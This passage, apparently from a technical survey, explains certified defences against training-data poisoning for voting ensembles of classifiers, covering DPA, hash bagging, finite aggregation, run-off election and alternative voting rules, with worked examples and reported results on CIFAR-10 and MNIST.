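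*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three models and three images. Each model is wrong about a different image, so every image has two correct votes and one wrong one. An attacker who controls one model can overturn the prediction for any single image by choosing a model that was right about it. But whichever model the attacker chooses, the image that model already got wrong keeps its two correct votes. Certifying each prediction separately therefore guarantees none of them, even though at least one of the three always stays correct.

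Wang and colleagues measured the difference for attack size 1, where a computer can try each shard in turn. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, DPA classified 70.15% of the test images correctly. One change could threaten up to 2.30% of the images if the attacker could choose a different one for each image, but no single change could threaten more than 1.36% at once. The guaranteed accuracy was therefore 68.79% rather than 67.85%. Across all their settings, the two figures differed by 0 to 0.96 points, and the difference mostly shrank as d grew. With d = 32 on the same task, it was 0.42 points. The method quickly becomes impractical for larger attacks, because 1,600 shards already form about 1.28 million pairs.

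Chen and colleagues handle larger attacks with another integer program, which they apply to ordinary bagging and to hash bagging, their more robust version. In ordinary bagging, some examples end up in many training sets by chance. If 50 sets of 1,000 images each are drawn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an average image appears in one set, but roughly twenty should appear in six or more. An attacker who alters five well-chosen images from those twenty can take over more than half of the models.

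Hash bagging removes these lucky examples. One hash function splits the entire dataset into k disjoint training sets. If the developer wants more models, a different hash function splits the entire dataset again, and so on. Each example belongs to at most one training set per hash function, so with d hash functions it helps train at most d models. With a single hash function, the method is DPA.

For an ensemble of this kind, the integer program has one unknown per model, equal to 1 if the attacker corrupts the model and 0 otherwise. It has these parts:

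- For each hash function, the attacker may corrupt at most r of the models it supplies, where r is the attack size.
- On each test input, the original winner loses the votes of all corrupted models that had chosen it.
- Each rival gains the votes of all corrupted models that had not chosen it.
- The solver maximises the number of test inputs on which some rival overtakes the winner, taking the tie rule into account.

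Subtracting this maximum from the size of the test set gives the minimum number of predictions left unchanged by any attack of size r. Counting only inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly gives a guaranteed accuracy. The program for ordinary bagging needs one unknown per training example, while hash bagging needs only one per model, though both problems are still NP-hard.

To make them tractable, Chen and colleagues first discard inputs whose margin is too large for any attack of size r to overcome. They then divide the remaining inputs into batches, solve each batch separately and add up the damage. This is safe because letting the attacker choose a different attack for each batch can only overstate the damage. With one input per batch, the result is the ordinary per-input certificate. Larger batches give stronger guarantees but take the solver much longer. On CIFAR-10, with 50 models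 and two seconds of solving time per input, the best batch size rose from 75 inputs at small attack sizes to 200 at attack size 20.

| Attack size | Certified one input at a time | Whole test set, undivided | Whole test set, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.6% | 59.9% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 47.1% | 48.5% | 51.1% |
| 15 | 33.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |
| 20 | 19.6% | 20.1% | 22.3% |

These figures are guaranteed accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 50 models. The batches do better than the undivided problem because the solver ran out of time on the undivided one. Batching adds about 3 to 4 points to the per-input figures without extra training. Each model trained on 1/50 of the data, so a single hash function supplied all the training sets and the ensemble was DPA's. Since these sets don't overlap, the gain comes entirely from certifying many predictions together.

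The advantage depends on the data and tends to shrink as attacks grow. On a two-class dataset of electricity prices with 20 models, a single change could overturn 142 of 10,000 predictions when each input is counted separately, but at most 85 of them at once. On a bank-marketing dataset, the collective program cut the number of vulnerable predictions by 30% at attack size 1, but by less than 5% at attack size 5. An attacker with more changes has far more combinations to choose from and can more easily find one that works against nearly all the vulnerable inputs.

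A collective certificate guarantees how many predictions in a fixed test set will survive, but not which ones. A hospital that wants to know whether one diagnosis is safe still needs the per-input radius.

Overlap did not help hash bagging. When Chen and colleagues added models while keeping the training-set size fixed on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, robustness rose until the sets used up the data exactly once, then declined slightly. This is because each hash function places an inserted example independently, so an attacker can search for an example that lands on the most damaging model in every partition. In finite aggregation, an example's shard determines all d models that train on it, so the attacker cannot pick them separately, and disagreement among them limits the damage.

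### The half-of-voters ceiling

Under the worst-case voter assumption, no certificate can cover an attack that reaches more than half of the models, however exactly the damage is counted. The attacker can make all of those models vote for the same rival class, which then has a majority even if the clean vote was unanimous.

Suppose an ensemble has G models and one change reaches at most s of them. Then r changes reach at most r·s models, so the attacker needs more than

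G / (2s)

changes to be sure of overturning every prediction. (Chen and colleagues print the size of the training set where the number of models, G, belongs.) In DPA, G = k and s = 1, which gives k/2. In finite aggregation, G = kd and s = d, which again gives k/2. Training d times as many models gains nothing here, because each change reaches d times as many. The same holds for other kinds of data: *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* keeps s at 1 by placing every edge or label of a graph in exactly one part.

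For DPA and hash bagging, no certificate can exceed k/2 changes, because the attacker can always choose changes that reach different models. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' ensemble of 50 models classified 6,996 of the 10,000 test images correctly, but only 39 of those predictions were certified at attack size 25. In finite aggregation, the shards may share so many models that the attacker needs somewhat more than k/2 changes. Theorem 2 counts the shared models repeatedly, so it can never certify more than k/2 changes, but an exact count might.

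There is a limit to how many more changes an exact count can certify. Each model trains on 1/k of the shards, so the probability that it uses none of r randomly chosen shards is at most (1 − 1/k)ʳ. On average, r shards therefore reach at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ʳ of the models, and an attacker can choose r shards that reach at least that share. The share passes one half when r is about 0.69k, so for k = 50 an exact count could never certify more than 34 changes, compared with 25 under Theorem 2. The experiments of Hammoudeh and Lowd show no sign that ensembles exceed the Theorem 2 limit in practice. With k = 25, where an exact count could certify at most 16 changes, their overlapping ensembles certified no predictions at attack size 15 on the life expectancy and spam datasets.

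## Run-off election: the two-round vote and its certificate

Run-off election (ROE), which Rezaei and colleagues presented at ICML 2023, adds a second round in which every model votes between the top two classes from the first round, including models that first chose neither. ROE changes only how the ensemble combines its models' outputs, so a developer who already has a DPA or finite aggregation ensemble can adopt it without retraining.

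### The two rounds

For each test input, ROE counts votes twice:

1. Every model votes for the class with its highest logit. The two classes with the most votes become the finalists.
2. Every model votes for whichever finalist has the higher logit. The finalist with more votes is the prediction.

In both rounds, ties go to the class with the lower index.

In voting theory, this rule is called plurality with run-off. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) defines it for voters who each rank all the candidates. A model's logits give such a ranking, so running each model once is enough to get its votes for both rounds.

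ROE uses only the order of the logits within each model and gives each model one vote per round. Adding logits across models would invalidate the certificate, because an attacker who controls one model could make it score a class high enough to outweigh all the other models together.

Ooi's student thesis from Imperial College London, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, gives a small example. Six models classify a picture. Three vote for cat, two for dog and one for horse. The model that voted for horse ranks cat above dog, so cat wins the second round by 4 to 2. If an attacker switches one model from cat to dog, dog wins by 3 to 2 under plurality voting. Under ROE, the second round is tied at 3–3 and cat still wins, assuming ties go to cat.

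### Why the gap usually widens

Take two finalists c and c′ with N(c) and N(c′) first-round votes. Of the models that chose neither, let u rank c higher and v rank c′ higher. In the second round, c leads by

N(c) − N(c′) + (u − v)

The gap widens if most of these other models rank c above the other finalist, as they usually do when c is the correct class. A model that mistakes a picture of a cat for a horse has still learned something about cats, so it often gives cat its second-highest score. Dog has no such advantage, so most of these models rank cat above dog.

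The gap can grow more when more models vote for classes outside the top two, so it can grow most on difficult datasets with many classes and weak models. If all models agree, it cannot grow. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) points out that plurality and run-off are the same rule when there are only two classes. That paper combines run-off voting with an ensemble that splits the data by feature instead of by example.

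The second round can also replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. Suppose the correct class leads the first round by 8 votes to 6, and six more models vote for other classes. If five of those six rank the runner-up higher, the runner-up wins the second round by 11 to 9. The reverse can also happen, with a correct class that came second winning the run-off. Whenever one of the finalists is correct, every model that chose neither finalist has misclassified the input, so these models' scores are weaker evidence than the first choices. ROE gives both equal weight, which is why accuracy on clean data can fall slightly even as the certificates improve.

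### What an attacker must achieve

Let c be the class that ROE predicts and s the other finalist. An attacker who wants a different prediction has two routes.

- Keep c out of the final. Two other classes must both finish ahead of c in the first round.
- Let c into the final and beat it there. If s is to do this, it only has to win the direct contest with c, since it is already a finalist. Any other class must also overtake s in the first round.

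The worst-case assumption about each model now covers all of its scores. An attacker who changes one training example can control the affected model's first-round vote and its vote in every possible run-off, so a single corrupted model can help a challenger both reach the run-off and win it.

Rezaei and colleagues build the certificate from two kinds of number:

- The one-against-one certificate V₁(a, b) is a number of changes that b needs, at the very least, to overtake a.
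- The two-against-one certificate V₂(c; a, b) is a number of changes that a and b need, at the very least, to both overtake c.

Both of these refer to first-round votes. Write V₁*(c, c′) for the one-against-one certificate in a direct contest, where every model votes for either c or c′. Theorem 3.4 in their paper combines these numbers as follows:

R1 = minimum over all pairs a, b (neither equal to c) of V₂(c; a, b)

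R2 = minimum over all c′ ≠ c of max{V₁(s, c′), V₁*(c, c′)}

No attack smaller than min(R1, R2) changes the prediction.

To see why, suppose an attack makes the ensemble predict some other class c′. If c is no longer a finalist, both new finalists have overtaken it, which takes at least R1 changes. If c is still a finalist, c′ is the other finalist and has beaten c in the direct contest, which takes at least V₁*(c, c′) changes. If c′ is not s, it has also overtaken s in the first round, which takes at least V₁(s, c′) changes; if c′ is s, this number is 0. The attack has achieved both, so its size is at least the larger of the two numbers.

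The theorem takes the larger number rather than the sum because the same changes can serve both purposes. It then takes the minimum over challengers because the attacker can choose the easiest one.

The theorem rules out successful attacks of any size below min(R1, R2), so the certified radius is min(R1, R2) − 1. Hammoudeh and Lowd restate the theorem to give the radius directly.

### Computing the certificate for disjoint shards

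Both certificates depend on the gap between two classes, adjusted for the tie rule. Define g(a, b) as N(a) − N(b), plus 1 if a has the lower index and so wins ties. Class a is ahead of b exactly when g(a, b) is at least 1, so an attacker who wants b ahead of a must reduce g(a, b) to 0 or below.

With disjoint shards, one change affects one model and closes the gap by at most 2. The one-against-one certificate is therefore

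V₁(a, b) = ⌈g(a, b) / 2⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and V₁ is 0 if b is already ahead. The formula for V₁* is the same, with the votes from the direct contest. Subtracting 1 from V₁ gives DPA's radius for the same pair of classes.

When two classes a and b must both overtake c, each change to a first choice affects two gaps at once.

| Change to one model's vote | g(c, a) shrinks by | g(c, b) shrinks by | Total |
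|---|---|---|---|
| From c to a | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| From c to b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| From c to a fourth class | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| From a fourth class to a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From a to b | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A switch from c to a or from c to b does at least as much damage to both gaps as any of the others, so the attacker never needs anything else. Write i and j for the two gaps, and dp[i, j] for the fewest changes that close both. The attacker makes one of the two switches and then faces the same problem with smaller gaps:

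dp[i, j] = 1 + min(dp[i − 1, j − 2], dp[i − 2, j − 1])

This applies as long as both gaps are at least 2. If either gap is 1 or less, then

dp[i, j] = ⌈max(i, j) / 2⌉

because the attacker can put every change into the larger gap. Each of those changes also takes a vote from c, which is enough to close a gap of 1. If a class is already ahead of c, its gap counts as 0.

The "dp" stands for dynamic programming, which solves small cases first and stores the answers for use in larger ones. A program fills in the table once for a given number of models and reuses it for every test input. For each input, it only has to look up each pair of rival classes: 36 pairs for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 861 for the 43 kinds of traffic sign in GTSRB.

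The recursion also has a closed form. For gaps of 0 or more, dp[i, j] is the largest of ⌈i/2⌉, ⌈j/2⌉ and ⌈(i + j)/3⌉. The attacker needs at least this many changes because each one reduces either gap by at most 2 and their sum by at most 3. This many is also enough, because the attacker can divide the changes between a and b so that both gaps close.

### Twenty voters

Suppose 20 models trained on disjoint shards classify an input. Eight choose A, six choose B, four choose C and two choose D, and ties go to the earlier letter. In direct contests, A beats B by 13 to 7, C by 14 to 6 and D by 15 to 5.

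Under plurality voting, A leads B by two votes. One change can produce a 7–7 tie, which A wins. A second change makes B win, so the certified radius is 1.

Under ROE, A and B are the finalists and A wins. To keep A out of the final, two other classes must overtake it. A's gaps are 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 to B, 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 to C and 8 − 2 + 1 = 7 to D. The cheapest pair is B and C, for which the recursion gives:

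- dp[3, 5] = 1 + min(dp[2, 3], dp[1, 4])
- dp[2, 3] = 1 + min(dp[1, 1], dp[0, 2]) = 1 + min(1, 1) = 2
- dp[1, 4] = ⌈4/2⌉ = 2
- so dp[3, 5] = 1 + 2 = 3

The pairs B and D, and C and D, both need four changes, so R1 = 3.

An attacker can keep A out of the final with three changes. Switching two of A's voters to C and one to B leaves five votes for A, seven for B and six for C, so B and C advance. Two changes would not be enough. Even if both took votes from A, A would keep six and B and C would have twelve between them, but they would need at least seven each to eliminate A.

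For the second round, each challenger has to qualify and then beat A.

| Challenger | Changes to overtake B in round one | Changes to beat A directly | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | ⌈(13 − 7 + 1)/2⌉ = 4 | 4 |
| C | ⌈(6 − 4 + 1)/2⌉ = 2 | ⌈(14 − 6 + 1)/2⌉ = 5 | 5 |
| D | ⌈(6 − 2 + 1)/2⌉ = 3 | ⌈(15 − 5 + 1)/2⌉ = 6 | 6 |

B is the easiest challenger, so R2 = 4. The certificate is min(3, 4) = 3, and the certified radius is 2, one more than under plurality voting.

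The attack that defeats plurality switches two of A's voters to B, so B leads the first round by 8 to 6. A is still a finalist and wins the direct contest by 11 to 9, with votes from models that first chose C or D. Those votes account for the extra change. The weakest point is now the first round, where they do not count for A.

Small differences in the definitions matter at this scale. Hammoudeh and Lowd count the changes that the winner survives and start their recursion from a different base case, chosen to make the guarantee tight. Their version gives 2 for the first round and 3 for the second, matching the figures above. Ooi subtracts 1 at the end, as Rezaei and colleagues' definition requires, but gives a first-round gap that is one vote too small. With that gap, the first round needs dp[2, 4] = 2 changes, so the radius is 1 and the gain over plurality disappears.

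### When the run-off raises the radius

If the predicted class also led the first round, keeping it out of the final takes at least as many changes as defeating it under plurality voting, because two classes must overtake it instead of one. So the run-off radius can be smaller than the plurality radius only if the predicted class's direct contest with some other class is closer than its first-round contest with the nearest rival.

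This would happen if only two of the six models that chose C or D ranked A above B. The final between A and B would end 10–10, and A would win on the tie-break with a radius of 0, compared with 1 under plurality. If only one of the six ranked A above B, B would win 11–9, also with a radius of 0.

A class that finishes second in the first round but wins the run-off has another weakness. The attacker can eliminate it by getting just one more class past it in the first round. In that last case, two changes that move votes from B to C could keep B out of the run-off.

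The dog photograph used to introduce DPA is a more typical example. Dog had 25 votes, cat 13, horse 8 and deer 4, and dog beat cat by 34 to 16 in a direct contest. Cat has the lower index, so it needs ⌈18/2⌉ = 9 changes to win the final. The way to keep dog out of the final with the fewest changes is to move both cat and horse ahead of it. Their gaps are 12 and 18, so this takes ⌈30/3⌉ = 10 changes. If dog's direct leads over horse and deer are also at least 18 votes, the certificate is 9 and the certified radius rises from 5 to 8.

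ROE does not raise the ceiling of k/2. If the first round is unanimous, the attacker would have to corrupt about two thirds of the models to put two other classes ahead of the winner, but only half to make another class win the second round.

### Where the theorem understates the radius

The certificate is valid but sometimes too low, because it uses the larger of two requirements, and meeting both can take more poisoning than meeting either one alone. This happens when the models whose votes would help a challenger reach the final are different from the ones whose votes it needs to win there.

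Suppose 19 models vote, 11 for A, six for B and two for C, with ties again going to the earlier letter. The six models that chose B rank C above A, and the two that chose C rank A above B. In direct contests, A beats B 13 to 6 and C 11 to 8.

Closing C's gap of 5 to B in the first round takes at least three changes, and closing its gap of 4 to A in the direct contest takes at least two. The theorem uses the larger number, 3. B would need four changes to win the final, and eliminating A in the first round would take six, so the certificate is 3 and the certified radius is 2.

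Yet no attack with three changes succeeds. To win the final, C must gain at least two votes from models that prefer A, since the models that chose B already rank C above A. Each of those switches moves C only one vote closer to B in the first round. Closing the remaining gap of 3 takes two more changes, even if both take votes from B. The smallest successful attack therefore has four changes, and the true radius under the worst-case voter assumption is 3. For this input, the theorem certifies only two changes, the same as plurality, although the two-round vote is harder to attack.

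Election researchers call the exact number the margin of victory, which is the smallest number of voters who can change the result by voting differently. With disjoint shards and the worst-case voter assumption, it is also the size of the smallest successful attack, so Rezaei and colleagues' certificate is a lower bound on it. Xia shows in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* that the margin for plurality with run-off is computable in polynomial time. Xia allows several winners in a tie, so a program for ROE would have to apply the fixed tie rule instead. An exact certificate for disjoint shards is therefore feasible, but it would raise the radius only for inputs like this one, where qualifying and winning require different votes.

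### Overlapping shards

The theorem also holds for finite aggregation, but V₁ and V₂ need new formulas.

For the one-against-one certificate, Rezaei and colleagues add up the shards' poisoning powers, largest first, and V₁ is the number of shards needed to reach the gap. For first-round votes, V₁ is one more than the certificate of Wang and colleagues.

In a direct contest between c and c′, no model can vote for a third class, so each model that ranks c above c′ adds 2 to its shard's power and every other model adds 0. When models vote for their top class among all classes, a model that chooses a third class adds 1, whichever of the two it ranks higher. In the direct contest, such a model adds to c's lead if it prefers c, but the attacker also gains 2 instead of 1 by corrupting it.

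The two-against-one certificate can't use the recursion, which requires every change to have the same two options. In the two-against-one case, the damage differs between shards, and two shards may train the same model. Rezaei and colleagues therefore use the sum of the two gaps, g(c, a) + g(c, b). If a and b both overtake c, both gaps are at most 0, so their sum is too. A corrupted model's original first choice determines how much it can reduce the sum at most.

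| First choice before the attack | Most that the sum can shrink |
|---|---|
| c | 3 |
| A class other than a, b and c | 1 |
| a or b | 0 |

These weights follow from the table of vote changes above. Moving a vote from c to a or b reduces the sum by 3, while moving one from a fourth class reduces it by at most 1. Moving a vote from a to b narrows one gap as much as it widens the other, which leaves the sum unchanged.

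Corrupting a shard can reduce the sum g(c, a) + g(c, b) by at most the total weight of the d models that train on that shard. The program sorts the shards by this total weight and counts how many it takes for the running total to reach the sum. That count is a valid V₂, but it can be too low because, like Theorem 2, it counts shared models repeatedly.

The sum alone can give too low a bound when one gap is much larger than the other. If the gaps are 3 and 15 and the shards are disjoint, the sum of 18 gives a bound of six changes, but closing the gap of 15 takes eight. If a is already ahead of c, its negative gap lowers the sum further. Both classes must overtake c, so V₁(c, a) and V₁(c, b) are also valid lower bounds, and a program can take the largest of the three. With disjoint shards, this maximum is in effect the closed form of the recursion.

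### Combining the two refinements

Finite aggregation and ROE both exploit the models that vote for third classes, so their gains don't simply add up. For example, in the cat picture used to explain finite aggregation, DPA had a radius of 0 with three votes for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. Twelve overlapping models whose neighbours always disagreed raised the radius to 1.

Suppose every model that didn't choose cat ranks cat second. Applying ROE to the six disjoint models then also raises the radius to 1. Bird reaches the final on the tie-break and loses to cat by 5 to 1. Because bird wins ties, it needs two changes to win the final. Keeping cat out of the final also takes two changes.

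With ROE and twelve overlapping models, the radius is still 1. Cat's lead over bird grows from four votes in the first round to eight in the final, which cat wins by 10 to 2. But finite aggregation relied on disagreement between neighbouring models, and the final removes most of it. A shard that trains one model voting for cat and one voting for dog had a power of 3 against bird in the first round. In the final, both models vote for cat, so the shard has a power of 4, and two such shards can erase the eight-vote lead.

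Larger ensembles do gain from the combination, but less than they gain from overlap under plurality voting. In the earlier calculation with k = 250, the winner had 40% of the votes and the rival 20%. Suppose three quarters of the models that voted for any other class prefer the winner to the rival. The winner then takes 70% of the votes in the final. The table compares the plurality radius with the number of changes the winner can withstand in the final alone.

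| Spreading degree d | Plurality radius | Changes survived in the final |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (disjoint shards) | 25 | 50 |
| 16 | 29 | 52 |
| 32 | 31 | 55 |
| Limit | at most 41 | at most 71 |

At d = 32, overlap adds 24% to the plurality radius but only 10% to the radius for the final. The gain is smaller in the final because 70% of the models vote for the winner, so many more shards train only, or almost only, those models, and the attacker corrupts these shards first. The first round can still limit the certificate to a smaller radius. With disjoint shards and a third-placed class that has 10% of the votes, about 42 changes are enough to keep the winner out of the final.

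## Other voting rules, and run-off voting on split features

Run-off election uses two votes from each model, but a model's logits rank every class, so much of the ranking goes unused. A rule that uses more of the ranking can raise the certificate, as long as one corrupted model cannot change the result more than it could under run-off election. Averaged scores, Borda counts and pairwise contests use more of the ranking, but they differ widely in how much a corrupted model can change the result. The certificates and worked examples for these rules are original calculations for disjoint shards, not published results. A brief search for published poisoning certificates that use Borda counts, pairwise contests or instant-runoff voting found none.

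### Averaged scores

Adding raw logits across models would let one corrupted model decide the result. A developer can prevent this by clipping the scores or converting them into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. If a model gives the winner probability p and a rival probability q, an attack can at worst change these to 0 and 1, so the gap between the two classes' totals shrinks by at most 1 + p − q. To certify a prediction, a program adds up these amounts, largest first, and counts how many models it takes to close the gap.

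If every model were certain, these amounts would be 2, 1 and 0, as in plurality voting. Less certain models add less to the total when clean, but a corrupted vote still counts in full. If all 50 models in an ensemble give one class 60% and another 40%, the totals differ by 10 and each corrupted model removes 1.2 from that difference, so the radius is 8. Under plurality voting, the same ensemble is unanimous and has a radius of 24 or 25, depending on the tie rule.

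Averaging does better than plurality voting when the less confident models are on the losing side. If 26 models give the winner 90% and the rival 10%, and the other 24 give the rival 55% and the winner 45%, the radius under averaging is 10, whereas plurality voting certifies at most one change.

Averaging logits within a single shard gives an attacker no extra power. Rezaei and colleagues test a variant of DPA that trains several models on each shard with different random seeds and averages their logits to produce one vote per group. An attacker who poisons the shard already controls the whole group's vote, so making the logits arbitrarily large does no further damage.

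### Borda counts

A Borda count gives each class points for its place in every model's ranking. With C classes, first place earns C − 1 points, second place C − 2, and last place none. Dey and Narahari (2015), in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, prove that under any rule that awards points by position, with none for last place, changing one vote moves the gap between the top two candidates by at most twice the points for first place. The limit is 2 for plurality but 2(C − 1) for Borda, or 18 with ten classes. Under Borda, a corrupted model that originally ranked the winner δ places above the rival can move the gap by C − 1 + δ, which reaches the limit if it ranked the winner first and the rival last.

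The gaps often don't grow enough to offset this. Suppose there are ten classes, and all 50 models agree on which class comes first and which comes second. The gap is only 50 points, one per model, and each corrupted model removes 10. The radius is 5 at most, a fifth of what plurality voting certifies. With the 43 classes of GTSRB, it would be 1.

Borda counts work better when there are few classes and first choices are divided. Suppose 20 models choose between A, B and C, with 8, 6 and 6 first choices. The models that choose B or C all rank A second, and those that choose A split their second choices evenly between B and C. A then has 28 points, and B and C have 16 each. Changing three models' rankings can at most tie B or C with A, and A wins ties, so the radius is 3. Plurality voting and run-off election both have a radius of 1, because moving one of A's votes to B and another to C puts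 A in last place.

*REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) is an empirical defence against altered test images. It uses Borda counts to combine ten rankings, two from each of the last five layers of a single network. It provides no certificate, and one poisoned training example could influence all ten rankings because they come from the same network.

### Pairwise contests

A Condorcet winner is a class that beats every other class in a direct contest. Several voting rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A corrupted model can switch its vote away from the winner in all C − 1 contests at once, but it has only one vote in each, so each winning margin shrinks by at most 2. These rules therefore use the whole ranking without increasing a corrupted model's effect on any one contest.

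The certificate needs only V₁*(c, c′), run-off election's one-against-one certificate for a direct contest. If an attack is smaller than this number for every rival, c still wins all its contests and remains the prediction. So

radius = (minimum over c′ ≠ c of V₁*(c, c′)) − 1

In the 20-model example that illustrated run-off election, the rivals needed 4, 5 and 6 changes to beat A directly, so the pairwise radius is 3. The radius for run-off election is 2 because three changes could keep A out of the final, a round that pairwise rules don't have.

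In other cases the run-off does better. Suppose A has 10 first-choice votes, B has 7 and C has 3. Head to head, A beats B by 13 to 7 but beats C by only 11 to 9.

| Challenger | Changes to overtake B in round one | Changes to beat A directly | Changes needed under run-off | Changes needed under a pairwise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Keeping A out of the final takes four changes, so C is the easiest challenger under both rules. The run-off radius is 2 and the pairwise radius is 1. C is A's closest opponent in a direct contest, but it has so few first choices that it is hard to get into the final.

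For each rival, the second-round part of the run-off certificate takes the larger of V₁*(c, c′) and another number, so it is never smaller than the pairwise certificate. A pairwise rule can therefore certify more only when the first round limits the run-off certificate, which is likely when models scatter their first choices over many classes. In the earlier example with 250 models and first-choice shares of 40%, 20% and 10%, the first round limited the radius to about 42, while the second round alone allowed 50. A pairwise rule would certify 50 if no other class came closer. In the three-class example above, a pairwise rule would certify 4 changes, compared with 1 for run-off election and 3 for the Borda count.

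Sometimes no class beats all the others. If three models rank the classes A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rule then needs a fallback, and the formula gives no certificate. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, uses a model in which each voter adopts a common ranking with some fixed probability and a random ranking otherwise. However small that probability, the chance of no Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of voters grows. Models trained for the same task should agree at least that much, so cycles should be rare in large ensembles.

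The fallback can also make the formula too pessimistic, because it may still elect the original class after an attack makes that class lose one contest. But while the simple formula takes only C − 1 comparisons, an exact count may be impractical to compute. Xia proves that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard for two well-known rules of this kind, Copeland and maximin.

Election research also compares how well voting rules resist manipulation, but the results don't carry over to poisoning. In Durand's model with ten candidates, run-off voting resists manipulation in large electorates once about 15% of voters adopt the common ranking, while plurality voting needs about 29%. The manipulators are voters who misreport their rankings to get a winner they prefer. A poisoner isn't limited to voters who prefer another winner, and does the most damage by corrupting models that voted for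 the original winner.

### More than two rounds

Rezaei and colleagues suggest elections with more than two rounds as future work, but they warn that the certificates may be hard to compute and that accuracy may fall because the logits are unreliable.

Instant-runoff voting eliminates the class with the fewest votes, passes each of its votes to the voting model's next choice, and repeats until one class remains. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2015) uses an election with 86 voters to show why the last round is a poor guide to robustness. A has 40 first choices, B 21, C 20 and D 5. D is eliminated and its votes pass to B, then C is eliminated and its votes pass to A, which beats B by 60 to 26. Overturning that last round would take 17 changed votes. But if three of D's voters put C second instead of B, B and C tie at 23 votes each. If B then loses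 the tie-break, all its votes pass to C, which beats A by 46 to 40.

A certificate must therefore cover every order in which an attacker could cause classes to be eliminated. There are 24 orders for four classes and about 3.6 million for ten. Xia proves that deciding whether a single changed vote can alter the result is NP-complete. This hardness comes from the number of candidates, however, and Blom and colleagues' algorithm found the exact margin in under two seconds for each of 25 elections in the United States by ruling out whole groups of elimination orders at once. At two seconds per input, certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take less than six hours. Datasets with dozens or hundreds of classes could be far harder.

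Extra rounds can raise or lower the radius. In the 86-voter election, a two-round vote would be more fragile, because moving one vote from B to C would put C in the final, where it beats A. In other cases, votes from eliminated classes can move a challenger that threatens the winner ahead of the runner-up, which makes the attack easier than under a two-round vote.

The second obstacle also applies to pairwise rules and Borda counts, because they use the lower parts of each model's ranking. Rezaei and colleagues defend the second-round votes by arguing that choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among all of them. Experiments would have to determine how far down the ranking the scores stay useful.

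### Splitting features instead of examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd apply the two-round vote to their method, feature partition aggregation, which trains every model in an ensemble on all the training examples but gives the models non-overlapping sets of features. A feature is one column of the data, such as the reading from one sensor or the pixel at one position in an image. For images, each of the T models gets every T-th pixel, and the rest are set to zero.

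This division is useful against an attacker who controls a source of features, such as one sensor in a network. The attacker can alter that sensor's readings in every training example and again at test time. This would affect every model in a DPA ensemble, but only one model when the features are split.

The certificate guarantees that an attacker cannot change the prediction by altering up to r features in any or all of the training examples, in the test input, or in both. A feature altered in both places counts once. Unlike DPA's guarantee, this one therefore covers a backdoor's trigger as well as its poisoned training data, provided that the two together involve at most r features. It does not cover inserted examples, because they would affect every model. The main theorem also assumes that the training labels are correct, though an extension lets each label influence only one model and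 counts a changed label like a changed feature.

The run-off analysis also applies to split features because it only requires that each change reach at most one model. Hammoudeh and Lowd count features instead of examples and keep the same two cases. Their paper gives two stopping conditions for the first-round recursion. In the main text, the recursion stops when both rivals' gaps are small, which is correct. In the supplement, it stops when either gap is small, which gives a valid but needlessly low number if one rival is close behind the winner and the other is far behind.

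They compared the two voting rules on CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, and MNIST, whose images have 784. The median radius below is in pixels, with misclassified images treated as having no robustness.

| Dataset | Models | Median radius, plurality | Median radius, run-off | Accuracy, plurality | Accuracy, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 11 | 13 | 62.4% | 62.4% |
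| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 4 | 5 | 53.3% | 53.5% |
| MNIST | 25 | 9 | 10 | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 60 | 9 | 12 | 83.5% | 87.2% |
| MNIST | 150 | 0 | 5 | 52.5% | 67.3% |

The run-off helps most where the models are weak. With 150 models, each receives only about five pixels of a digit, and the second round raises accuracy by almost 15 points. The lower-ranked scores of these models evidently still contain a good deal of information about the digit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy barely changes, and it falls by no more than 0.1 points in any of the listed ensembles.

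Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the certified fraction rises by at most 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.3 on MNIST, but their detailed MNIST results contain larger gains. With 240 models, accuracy rises from 28.1% to 48.3%, and the share certified against four altered pixels rises from 24.7% to 40.3%. However, these ensembles are too inaccurate to be of much use.

On MNIST, the voting rule also determines whether feature partition aggregation has a larger median radius than its main competitor, randomized ablation, which classifies many copies of a test image with most pixels hidden. Randomized ablation has a median radius of 10 pixels on both datasets, although its guarantee is probabilistic and covers only changes to the test image. On MNIST, feature partition aggregation has a median radius of 9 pixels with plurality voting and 12 with the run-off.

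The second round makes no difference on the two regression datasets, which cover temperatures and house prices, because the models there vote between only two outcomes.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of features mattered more than the voting rule. Giving each model evenly spaced pixels instead of random ones raised the certified fraction by up to 15.6 points, about four times the largest gain from the run-off. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried overlapping feature sets, using the certificate from finite aggregation. These sometimes did slightly better than random disjoint sets but often did worse than evenly spaced ones.

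## Measured gains in certified accuracy and radius

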